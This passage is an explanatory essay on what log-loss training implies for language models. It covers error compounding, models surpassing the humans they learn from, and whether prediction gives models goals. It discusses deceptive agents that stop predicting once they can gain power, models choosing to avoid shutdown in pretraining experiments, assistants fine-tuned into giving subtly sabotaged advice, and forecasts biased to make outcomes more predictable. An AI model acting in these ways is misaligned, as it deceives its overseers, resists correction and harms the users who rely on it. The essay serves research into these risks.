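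Even the low end is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors occur at a fixed, substantial rate and can't be corrected. If a run takes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, the chance per token of a fatal mistake can be only about 7 in a million. Agents can also run their code, read the error messages and try again, so many of their mistakes are not fatal.

Errors still matter, and small improvements in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. By the same formula, if every step has to be right, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the task length that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point, but also reports that models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are in the context, as exposure bias would predict. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before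 answering reduced it. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long puzzles are concentrated in a few hard steps, so checking those steps could help more than slightly lowering the error rate everywhere.

Developers also train these agents by reinforcement learning, so their success is not evidence about log loss alone. In this training, the model learns from text it has written itself, including attempts where it made a mistake and recovered. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the updates still amount to teacher forcing, with the model's own answers in place of human ones. They also doubt that rewards alone could teach a model to plan if it initially gave the right plan almost no probability.

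## Whether predicting human text limits a model to human ability

Language models learn mostly from text written by people, so it may seem that a model trained to predict this text can at best equal the people who wrote it. *What Broke & Why* argues that a model fine-tuned on worked examples will only match its demonstrators even if it imitates them perfectly, and that more examples cannot make it better than they are. Others have made the same argument about pretraining, and expect models to stop improving at human level because the internet text they learn from is at human level.

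The argument conflates three questions: what reaching the lowest possible loss would require a model to learn, how close training brings it to that loss, and how much of its knowledge it uses when given a task.

### What perfect prediction would take

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Its author picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the primes.

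Another of Yudkowsky's examples uses hash functions, which turn a string into a code that is quick to compute but very hard to reverse. A page might give the code and then the string, which is eight random lower-case letters. A model that cannot reverse the code would have a loss of 37.6 bits on the string, while one that could test all 209 billion possibilities would have almost none.

Text also records events that its author only observed. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in the laboratory, and a model has to predict those results from the earlier sections. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors who write case notes on a new disease they don't understand. Suppose half the patients farm bats, and 90% of the farmers develop a fever, compared with 20% of the others. A model that ignores occupation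 does best by giving every patient a 55% chance of fever, for an average loss of 0.99 bits. A model that has learned the pattern averages 0.60 bits, even if none of the doctors noticed it.

These examples show that the objective still rewards improvement beyond human level. Yudkowsky went further and called it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Jan Kulveit objected in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard. In Kulveit's view, people and models differ in what they predict and in how their limited resources are organised, and little about either difference can be inferred from the difficulty of a perfect score.

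### How much of that a model learns and shows

Much of the difficulty may never affect what a model learns. Some of it is irreducible entropy, like the 0.60 bits per patient that remain in the doctors example unless the notes contain something else that predicts fever. In the hash example, the code almost completely determines the string, so the loss is removable in principle. But a network that does a fixed amount of computation per token can't search billions of strings, so training has no practical way to reduce that loss.

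Another reply to Yudkowsky compares predicting human text to a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games, as random play would, has not shown that it can do so. Language models are also far from a perfect score, and nobody knows what loss a model would need to reach before it could do a given kind of original research.

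A model may also be more capable than its output shows. Log loss rewards it for repeating a common mistake as often as people make it, even if the network can compute the right answer. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. Kulveit doubts that models need to be much more capable than the people they predict, because the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to copy the process that causes it, and random errors are as unpredictable as lottery numbers.

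The reply with the encrypted game also raises the question of whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict human text, or by predicting it. One could test this by having a model forecast a news event directly, then having it continue a person's step-by-step reasoning about the same event. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning steps. Such a model can still go beyond its sources, for example by taking more steps than any of them did, but it depends on methods that people have written down.

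### People and models at the same task

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on the task that pretraining scores. In the first experiment, 60 people read passages of web text and guessed each next token, learning the right answer after every guess. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection of text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

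Log loss is harder to measure in people, because nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. In the second experiment, 54 people saw two candidate tokens, the real one and one that GPT-2 Small had generated, and said how likely each was to be the real one. Such comparisons are enough to recover a person's probability h(y) for the real token y, because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1:

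h(y) = 1 / Σ_x [h(x)/h(y)].

Suppose someone thinks the real token is twice as likely as one alternative, four times as likely as another, and far more likely than the rest. The likelihoods relative to the real token then sum to about 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so the real token's probability is about 1/1.75, or 57%. The researchers estimated the full sum from a small sample of alternatives for each of 120 passages. By this estimate, people had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters.

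The second result partly measures how well people state probabilities. Participants could choose only from 11 values between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand. The accuracy results are more convincing, although the gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that the models may have outperformed people because they store more general knowledge than a person, and that a model can outperform people at this task and still plan badly.

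These models date from 2019 to 2021, so models have been better than people at next-token prediction for years. But people still wrote more coherently than GPT-2. A writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to assign probabilities to all the plausible ones, including those that differ only in details, such as names, that hardly affect the quality of the text. Predicting text better than people therefore did not make these models better at the tasks people care about.

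### Chess models that outplay their training data

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suspected that a model trained on every human chess game would only learn to play like a human. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Transcendence* (2024). Using a database of about a billion games from the website Lichess, they trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict game records one character at a time. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The networks received no rules, board positions or player ratings. Each played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

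At a sampling temperature of 0.001, where the network almost always picks the most probable character, the first two networks reached ratings of about 1,500. Each was rated higher than every player in its training data, by roughly 500 points for the first network. Neither network achieved this at a temperature of 1, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this is to be expected if every player is equally likely to have made the move in any given position. With k players, log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are the average of the players' own. If R_i is player i's average reward, the model's is

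(R_1 + R_2 + … + R_k) / k,

and an average cannot exceed the largest of its terms.

Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position players find the best move 40% of the time and make each of six different mistakes 10% of the time. A perfect predictor plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.5, and always as the temperature approaches zero. A predictor sampled this way can therefore beat the player it imitates, even if it learned from only one player, as long as that player's mistakes are random. But if the other 60% of moves are all the same mistake, lowering the temperature toward zero makes the model play that mistake every time.

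The researchers checked the moves of the network trained on players rated up to 1,000, in games against the weakest Stockfish level.

| Temperature | Plays the engine's first choice | Plays one of its top five | Average estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.6% | 56.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 66.9% | 40.0% |

The average gain per move is small, and most of it comes from a few positions where the lower temperature avoids a serious mistake.

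The third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its data were not varied enough. In common positions, the moves in its training games were less diverse than those in the other two sets. Players rated 1,000 may also resemble players rated 1,500 who make extra random errors, whereas players rated 1,500 do not resemble much stronger players who make extra random errors. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only three networks and the measure of diversity leaves out most of the middle game. A rating of 1,500 is also far below the best human players, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

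### Combining what different people know

Authors tend to write about subjects they know, which gives a predictor another way to surpass them. Suppose lawyers answer 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and cryptographers do the reverse. Each group scores 60% on an even mixture of the two. If each group writes 90% of the text in its own field, a model that matches the text scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%, without any change in temperature. If both groups wrote equally often about both fields, the model would score 60%.

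Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this and two other routes by training models on invented facts from simulated experts. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. When the experts wrote mainly about their specialities, accuracy was nearly perfect even if each knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts.

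The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer, because each required combining one fact from each of two experts. A model with a billion parameters got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, although it had learned nearly all the separate facts. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. All the correct answers followed from facts that some expert already knew, and Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

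### The mathematical results of 2026

AI systems have since produced mathematics that no person had. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented an internal system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, settling a question open for about 90 years. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers. Human experts have also worked through an AI proof of a related result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

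These results show that AI systems that start from language models are not limited to human ability. They are much weaker evidence about log loss, because such systems have also had other training. A later commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* had already called the abilities of a model trained only to predict human text an academic question, since developers were adding synthetic data and training on human feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model in June, lists text generated by other models among the training data and mentions "substantial post-training". Alpöge may have used a different model in November, but nothing suggests that it was a base model.

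It can also be unclear which human text a model drew on for a result. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Alpöge and had put their drafts into an OpenAI tool. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that its model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions.

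The systems also did more than continue a text. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to reach their solution, and writing and checking the formal version took another 17. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A long search with a reliable check can find a proof even if the model gives it very low probability, so success doesn't show that the proof was a likely continuation of any text.

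Pretraining may still account for much of this success. Yue and colleagues' results on standard mathematics problems suggest that prediction can supply abilities that later training mainly makes reliable. The published results don't show whether that also holds for these proofs. A direct test would take a base model trained only on human text up to a certain date, give it a proof checker and many attempts, and see whether it could prove theorems that people first proved after that date. The controlled experiments show that prediction alone, with a simple change to the sampling, can produce a model better than any of the individuals it learned from. The models in those experiments improved on individuals by removing errors and combining existing knowledge, and it remains unknown how much new knowledge prediction alone could produce.

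## Whether log loss gives a model goals

A very capable model is more dangerous if it has aims that its developers did not choose. Training a model to minimise log loss does not imply that the trained model has low loss as an aim. People who infer this are misled partly by using one word for several different things.

### Loss as update, criterion and goal

During pretraining, the training program uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the network's parameters. The network never receives the loss as an input, so it can learn to predict well without representing the loss.

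The loss is also a criterion for selecting among possible models. Training finds parameters with a fairly low loss, and developers discard designs and checkpoints that do badly. Selecting by a criterion doesn't necessarily produce something that cares about it. Natural selection favoured animals that left many descendants, but most animals want food, warmth and mates, and have no concept of a descendant.

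Finally, a model could have low loss as a goal. This could mean a low number in the training computer's memory, an accurate prediction of the current token, or accurate predictions over many years. The first goal would give the model a reason to tamper with the computer, but the second would not.

People also call a loss function "aligned with" what its designer wants, such as good novels. This is imprecise, because a formula that updates a network does not contain the designer's goal. It is clearer to say how the model should think and act, and why training with this loss should produce that. One reply is that a vague word can still be useful for a problem nobody knows how to state exactly. Another reply is that it helps to ask whether bad behaviour would have a high loss, because gradient descent tends to correct such behaviour given enough time.

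A related dispute is over how much we can infer from the fact that one way of thinking would have a lower loss than another. Developers usually stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum. Ordinary training can also miss good parameters, since a small network that learns to copy a larger model's probabilities can reach a lower loss than the same network trained directly on the data. A more careful approach is to take a certain level of performance as given and infer which of the algorithms that reach it would be easiest for training to find. This is reasonable, but nobody knows in much detail what makes an algorithm easy to find.

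### Why many aims fit the same loss

Two networks that give the same probabilities on every training text have the same loss, whatever computations produced those probabilities. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists nine things that a language model with a low loss might be, from a loose collection of heuristics to an agent seeking power. Three of them show how models could make the same predictions in training but differ later.

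| What the model might be | Why it predicts training text well | What it might do in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor | It computes likely continuations | Compute likely continuations there too |
| An agent that wants accurate predictions over the long run | Accuracy is its goal | Predict badly now to make later predictions easier |
| A deceptive agent with an unrelated goal | Bad predictions would lead training to change it | Stop predicting once it can gain power |

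The second agent cannot benefit from its strategy during pretraining. Under teacher forcing, the model's predictions do not change the tokens that follow, so a deliberately bad prediction raises the loss without making later tokens easier to predict. Pretraining therefore does not reward this kind of long-term planning, but it does not rule out a model that would plan if its predictions could affect later tokens.

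A question on the forum LessWrong, *Why doesn't the presence of log-loss for probabilistic models*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that any capable system's goals should overlap with people's. A loss with its sign reversed is a utility function, which measures how much an agent values each outcome. Most successful models minimise some form of log loss, so the question argues that any capable system must partly value truth, as people do.

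The first step treats the loss used to adjust a network as the network's own goal. Log loss also rewards matching what people write, including their mistakes. Even if a system seeks accurate beliefs, it may seek them only as a means to another goal. A burglar and a night guard both benefit from an accurate plan of the building. The LessWrong question mentions this idea, known as instrumental convergence, but still counts accurate belief as part of what the system values. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so finding them in a capable system is very little evidence about which goal it has.

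### Predictors that a prompt can steer

Hubinger and colleagues mostly explore the possibility that a language model is a predictive model of the world. Such a model estimates the state of the world and predicts what a "camera" pointed at it would show. For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turns events into training data, including what people choose to write, which pages a program collects, and how it filters them.

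A prompt then works as evidence about the situation the model is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there is no single solution, as a typical article with that title would. When they added "ARC Technical Report", which refers to a research group, it wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to present one. The addition changed the kind of document the model was predicting, but it could not give the model a solution it didn't have. This GPT-3.5 model had been through post-training, so the example is only suggestive about pretraining.

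Their main reason for optimism is that prediction may be the easiest objective to instil. Any network that predicts text well needs a detailed model of the world, so the difficulty of instilling a goal depends on how much more information it takes to specify the goal once that model exists. "Output the likeliest next observation" takes little, while "satisfy human preferences" takes much more because the network has to pick out which facts about people count as preferences. If the intended goal is complicated, training might more easily find a deceptive agent with a simple long-term goal, since such an agent can work out what its developers reward without having the intended goal built in. Deception loses most of this advantage if the intended goal is prediction, which is already simple.

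The network must also settle which data it is predicting in situations that never came up in training. For example, text from next year may or may not count. The simplest rule might be to predict whatever source of data seems most likely to have produced the input, but Hubinger and colleagues consider this rule dangerous. They also point out that a good predictor of people must be able to represent long-term planning, because people plan, and that further training could put this ability to other uses. They therefore call prediction the easiest problem of its kind that they know of, which is a weaker claim than calling it safe. No experiment has measured the kind of simplicity that the argument relies on.

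Several of the dangers they describe would remain even if a model were a perfect predictor. The most serious is that it might predict the output of another AI system. If a record shows an exceptionally strong chess game, the players were almost certainly people if the game dates from 1990, and a machine was almost certainly involved if it dates from 2022. Similar reasoning applies to research papers. Suppose AI systems write 1% of all papers, and one in a thousand of their papers reaches some very high quality, compared with one in a million papers by people. Given a prompt that implies this quality, a good predictor should assign a 91% probability to an AI having written the paper. If the likely author is an AI that wants to manipulate its readers, the best prediction is a manipulative paper. This is true even if the predictor has no goal of manipulating anyone and is less capable than the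 system it imitates.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing situations in which a person is the likely author, and not asking for more than people could plausibly produce. This limits what a user can get from the model, and the approach becomes harder as AI systems write more of the text online.

### Characters whose goals come from the text

Another account focuses on how a model represents authors rather than the world as a whole. The pseudonymous writer janus and the researcher Jacob Andreas proposed versions of it in 2022, and in 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described language models as playing roles. They share the idea that a base model can represent many characters, each with its own beliefs and goals, without having any of those goals itself.

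*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains why log loss would encourage this. An author's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next, so inferring them helps a model predict the rest of the text. Suppose half the reviewers on a website praise 90% of the films they see and the other half praise 10%. A model that ignores who is writing averages 1 bit of loss per verdict. A model that has identified the type of reviewer from earlier sentences averages 0.47 bits. Similarly, a model can better predict a chess player's moves by representing that the player wants to win, and a fraudster's emails by representing that the fraudster wants money.

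A base model continues both a fraudster's emails and a detective's report, and its loss is lowest when each continuation reflects its writer's goals. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) calls base models mixtures of personas for this reason, and describes instruction tuning as narrowing the mixture to one consistent voice. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a strong model could represent only an author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. The two accounts are compatible if the model represents authors as part of the world.

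In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend this account to chatbots. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which discusses whether these characters could count as individual minds, the older view treated all characters as short-lived. In the newer account, the Assistant has a privileged place, though the other characters remain available.

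Measurements inside networks give this some support. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied persona vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. It found them within the first 0.22% of pretraining for the open model OLMo-3. Adding these vectors to the finished chat model's activity still changed its character, so post-training had altered how the traits were expressed without erasing them. The experiments covered only four traits, and finding a direction for a trait does not show that a model has a complete character with goals.

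### How text changes the character

If a model's characters come from its training text, changing the text should change them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. The training text differed only in its material about AI. One version had most discussion of AI removed. Two others had synthetic documents added, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

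The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it questions with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The added documents covered the scenarios in one set of questions but not those in the other. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
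|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models had nearly the same objective, log loss on mostly the same text, but they made very different choices. The good examples had a large effect, including on scenarios they did not cover. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is mixed. Removing text about AI helped, but adding more bad examples raised the rate by only 6 points on the scenarios they covered and had no effect on others.

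Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can more easily suppress behaviour that a model represents clearly. The questions measure what a fairly small model predicts an assistant would choose, which may differ from what a capable agent does with real tools.

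Fine-tuning can change the character with far less text. In the best-known case, emergent misalignment, models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, became harmful in unrelated conversations. According to the summary in Envisioning's *Persona selection model*, harmful code is more likely to come from a malicious character than from a helpful assistant, so training on it shifts the model towards the malicious character.

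*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that fine-tuning examples can change an assistant's behavior even when they don't involve an assistant. The paper fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, someone insulted a helpful character, who then began to give subtly harmful advice. The fine-tuned assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. An assistant fine-tuned on stories without any sabotage gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations when users insulted it.

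A second experiment used stories in which a character never stated a dislike of spreadsheets but showed signs of it in their body language, while still giving good advice about them. After fine-tuning on these stories, another model, Kimi-K2.6, was less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks when offered a choice. The stories never showed anyone making such a choice, so the model had generalized beyond the behavior they described.

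When helpful characters in the stories had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the assistant mostly picked up the habit of the helpful ones. When a prompt made the model unhelpful, it picked up more from the dismissive ones. *Story Imprinting* suggests that this may conflict with the persona selection model, because the stories contained only people and no AI systems. The conflict seems mild if the Assistant is itself a composite of many human characters, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes it. The results count against the idea that log loss gives all models the same goal, because the same loss on different stories produced different preferences.

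### Forecasts that change what they predict

A model trained on a fixed corpus cannot lower its training loss by influencing the world, because the text already exists. The next word of a 2019 news article stays the same whatever probability the model gives it. Gradient descent and selection by training loss therefore do not favour models that try to influence the world. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training on such a corpus does not teach a model to ignore its own influence either, because the corpus contains no example in which that influence mattered. If people later act on the model's forecasts, its behaviour depends on how it generalises.

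*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative if they affect their own outcomes. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a model forecasts whether a town's petrol stations will run dry, and drivers react to the forecast. If it forecasts a 50% chance, enough drivers fill up early to make the chance 50%. If it forecasts 95%, far more fill up early and the chance becomes 95%. Either forecast would be honest and calibrated.

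| Forecast | Actual chance of a shortage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
| 95% | 95% | 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.29 bits |

A developer who tried both and kept the one with the lower loss would choose the shortage. Strict propriety does not prevent this, because it guarantees that an honest forecast has the lowest expected loss only when the forecast does not affect the probabilities. The expected loss of an honest forecast is the entropy of the outcome, so selection favours the most predictable outcome, whether or not anyone wants it.

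*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where a newspaper's forecast can cause a bank run. If the newspaper announces a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, the announced chance becomes the true one. The expected log losses are 0.47, 0.97 and 0.47 bits, so a forecaster minimising log loss would choose 10% or 90% over 60%, but would have no reason to prefer an improbable bank run to a probable one.

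The forecast with the lowest expected loss may not be honest. Suppose an event has probability 0.6 + 0.2r if the forecaster announces a probability of r. The only honest announcement is 0.75, which has an expected loss of 0.811 bits. Announcing about 0.81 raises the true probability to about 0.76 and lowers the expected loss to 0.802 bits. The forecast is less accurate, but the loss falls because the event becomes more predictable.

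Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper score has cases like this. They also showed that if the true probabilities depend smoothly on the forecast, and not in a specially arranged way, the best-scoring forecast almost never exactly matches the probabilities that result from it, as long as it gives every outcome some probability. They derived limits on the error too. In the example, each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true probability by 0.2 points. With two outcomes and that much influence, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by at most about 4.5 points under log loss, compared with 10 under the Brier score. For two outcomes, a score can be designed to make the error as small as one likes, but its penalty for the same mistake then varies enormously with the probability. No proper score can do this for three or more outcomes.

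### Which kinds of training reward influence

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss after taking into account how each possible model would change the data. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that results from its own use, with that data held fixed. Developers who repeatedly retrain on the latest data are in effect looking for a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to one if the loss is smooth and strongly convex in the parameters and the data do not change too much in response to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Deep networks generally lack the required convexity, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem in terms of predictions instead of parameters.

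In the bank example, retraining moves the forecast to 90% if it starts above 60%, and to 10% if it starts below. The process doesn't compare these two outcomes.

Ordinary gradient training behaves similarly. The program observes the outcome, then calculates the gradient as if the forecast had not affected that outcome, so the gradient averages zero at every self-fulfilling forecast. In the petrol example, a model that forecasts 50% gets no push towards 95%. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that other methods do create such a push. Reinforcement learning that treats a forecast as an action and its score as a reward will favour forecasts that bring about higher scores. A search over training settings will do the same if it keeps the setting with the best total score. Using loss as a selection criterion, rather than to calculate an update, can therefore change which forecasts training favours.

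Text written by models could bring such feedback into language-model training. If a model trains on its own samples, its predictions are already correct, because each token is drawn with the probability the model assigned to it. The average gradient is therefore zero, although random sampling can still make the model drift. But a model that always wrote the same sentence would have a loss of zero on its own text, so developers who compared models by that loss would choose it. If the text comes from an earlier model, the later model's loss cannot change that earlier model, which has finished training. An incentive to write predictable text would then appear only over several generations, if developers kept the training methods whose models wrote text that later models predicted with low loss.

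Online training, in which a developer keeps updating a deployed model on new data, is a more direct route to goals. Some of the new text will be people's reactions to what the model wrote. Log-loss updates still treat this text as fixed, so they don't reward the model for influencing it. But if the developer also chooses between versions by how well they predict their users, this selection favors versions that make users more predictable. Hubinger and colleagues warn that highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

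One proposed remedy is to have the model forecast what would happen if nobody read its forecast. This removes the forecast's direct effect on the outcome, but Hubinger and colleagues worry that other AI systems might anticipate the forecast and act on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several predictors compete in a zero-sum game. With two predictors, if each one's reward is its own score minus the other's, neither gains from an outcome that is easier for both to predict.

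### What post-training changes

The argument about fixed text applies to pretraining and instruction tuning, but not to reinforcement learning, where the model's earlier tokens become the context for its later ones and an agent's actions change the files and web pages it reads next. Rewarding the final result favours actions that influence what comes after them.

Hubinger and colleagues ask whether a model is still a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. It might be, if the training works like a long prompt and makes the model predict a particular kind of helpful author. They consider this plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. The planning machinery that the base model used to predict people might, after training, choose the model's outputs directly. Or specifying the right kind of author might take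 so much information that training would more easily find an agent with a simple goal of its own. Mixing pretraining text into the later training, or penalising large departures from the base model's probabilities, should make the first failure less likely.

Whether log loss gives a model goals affects how much control a developer has over it. If the model is still a predictor, a developer can change its behaviour by changing the situation or the author that it predicts. If it has become an agent with its own objective, it may keep pursuing that objective whatever the prompt, and it could give cooperative answers as a way of doing so.
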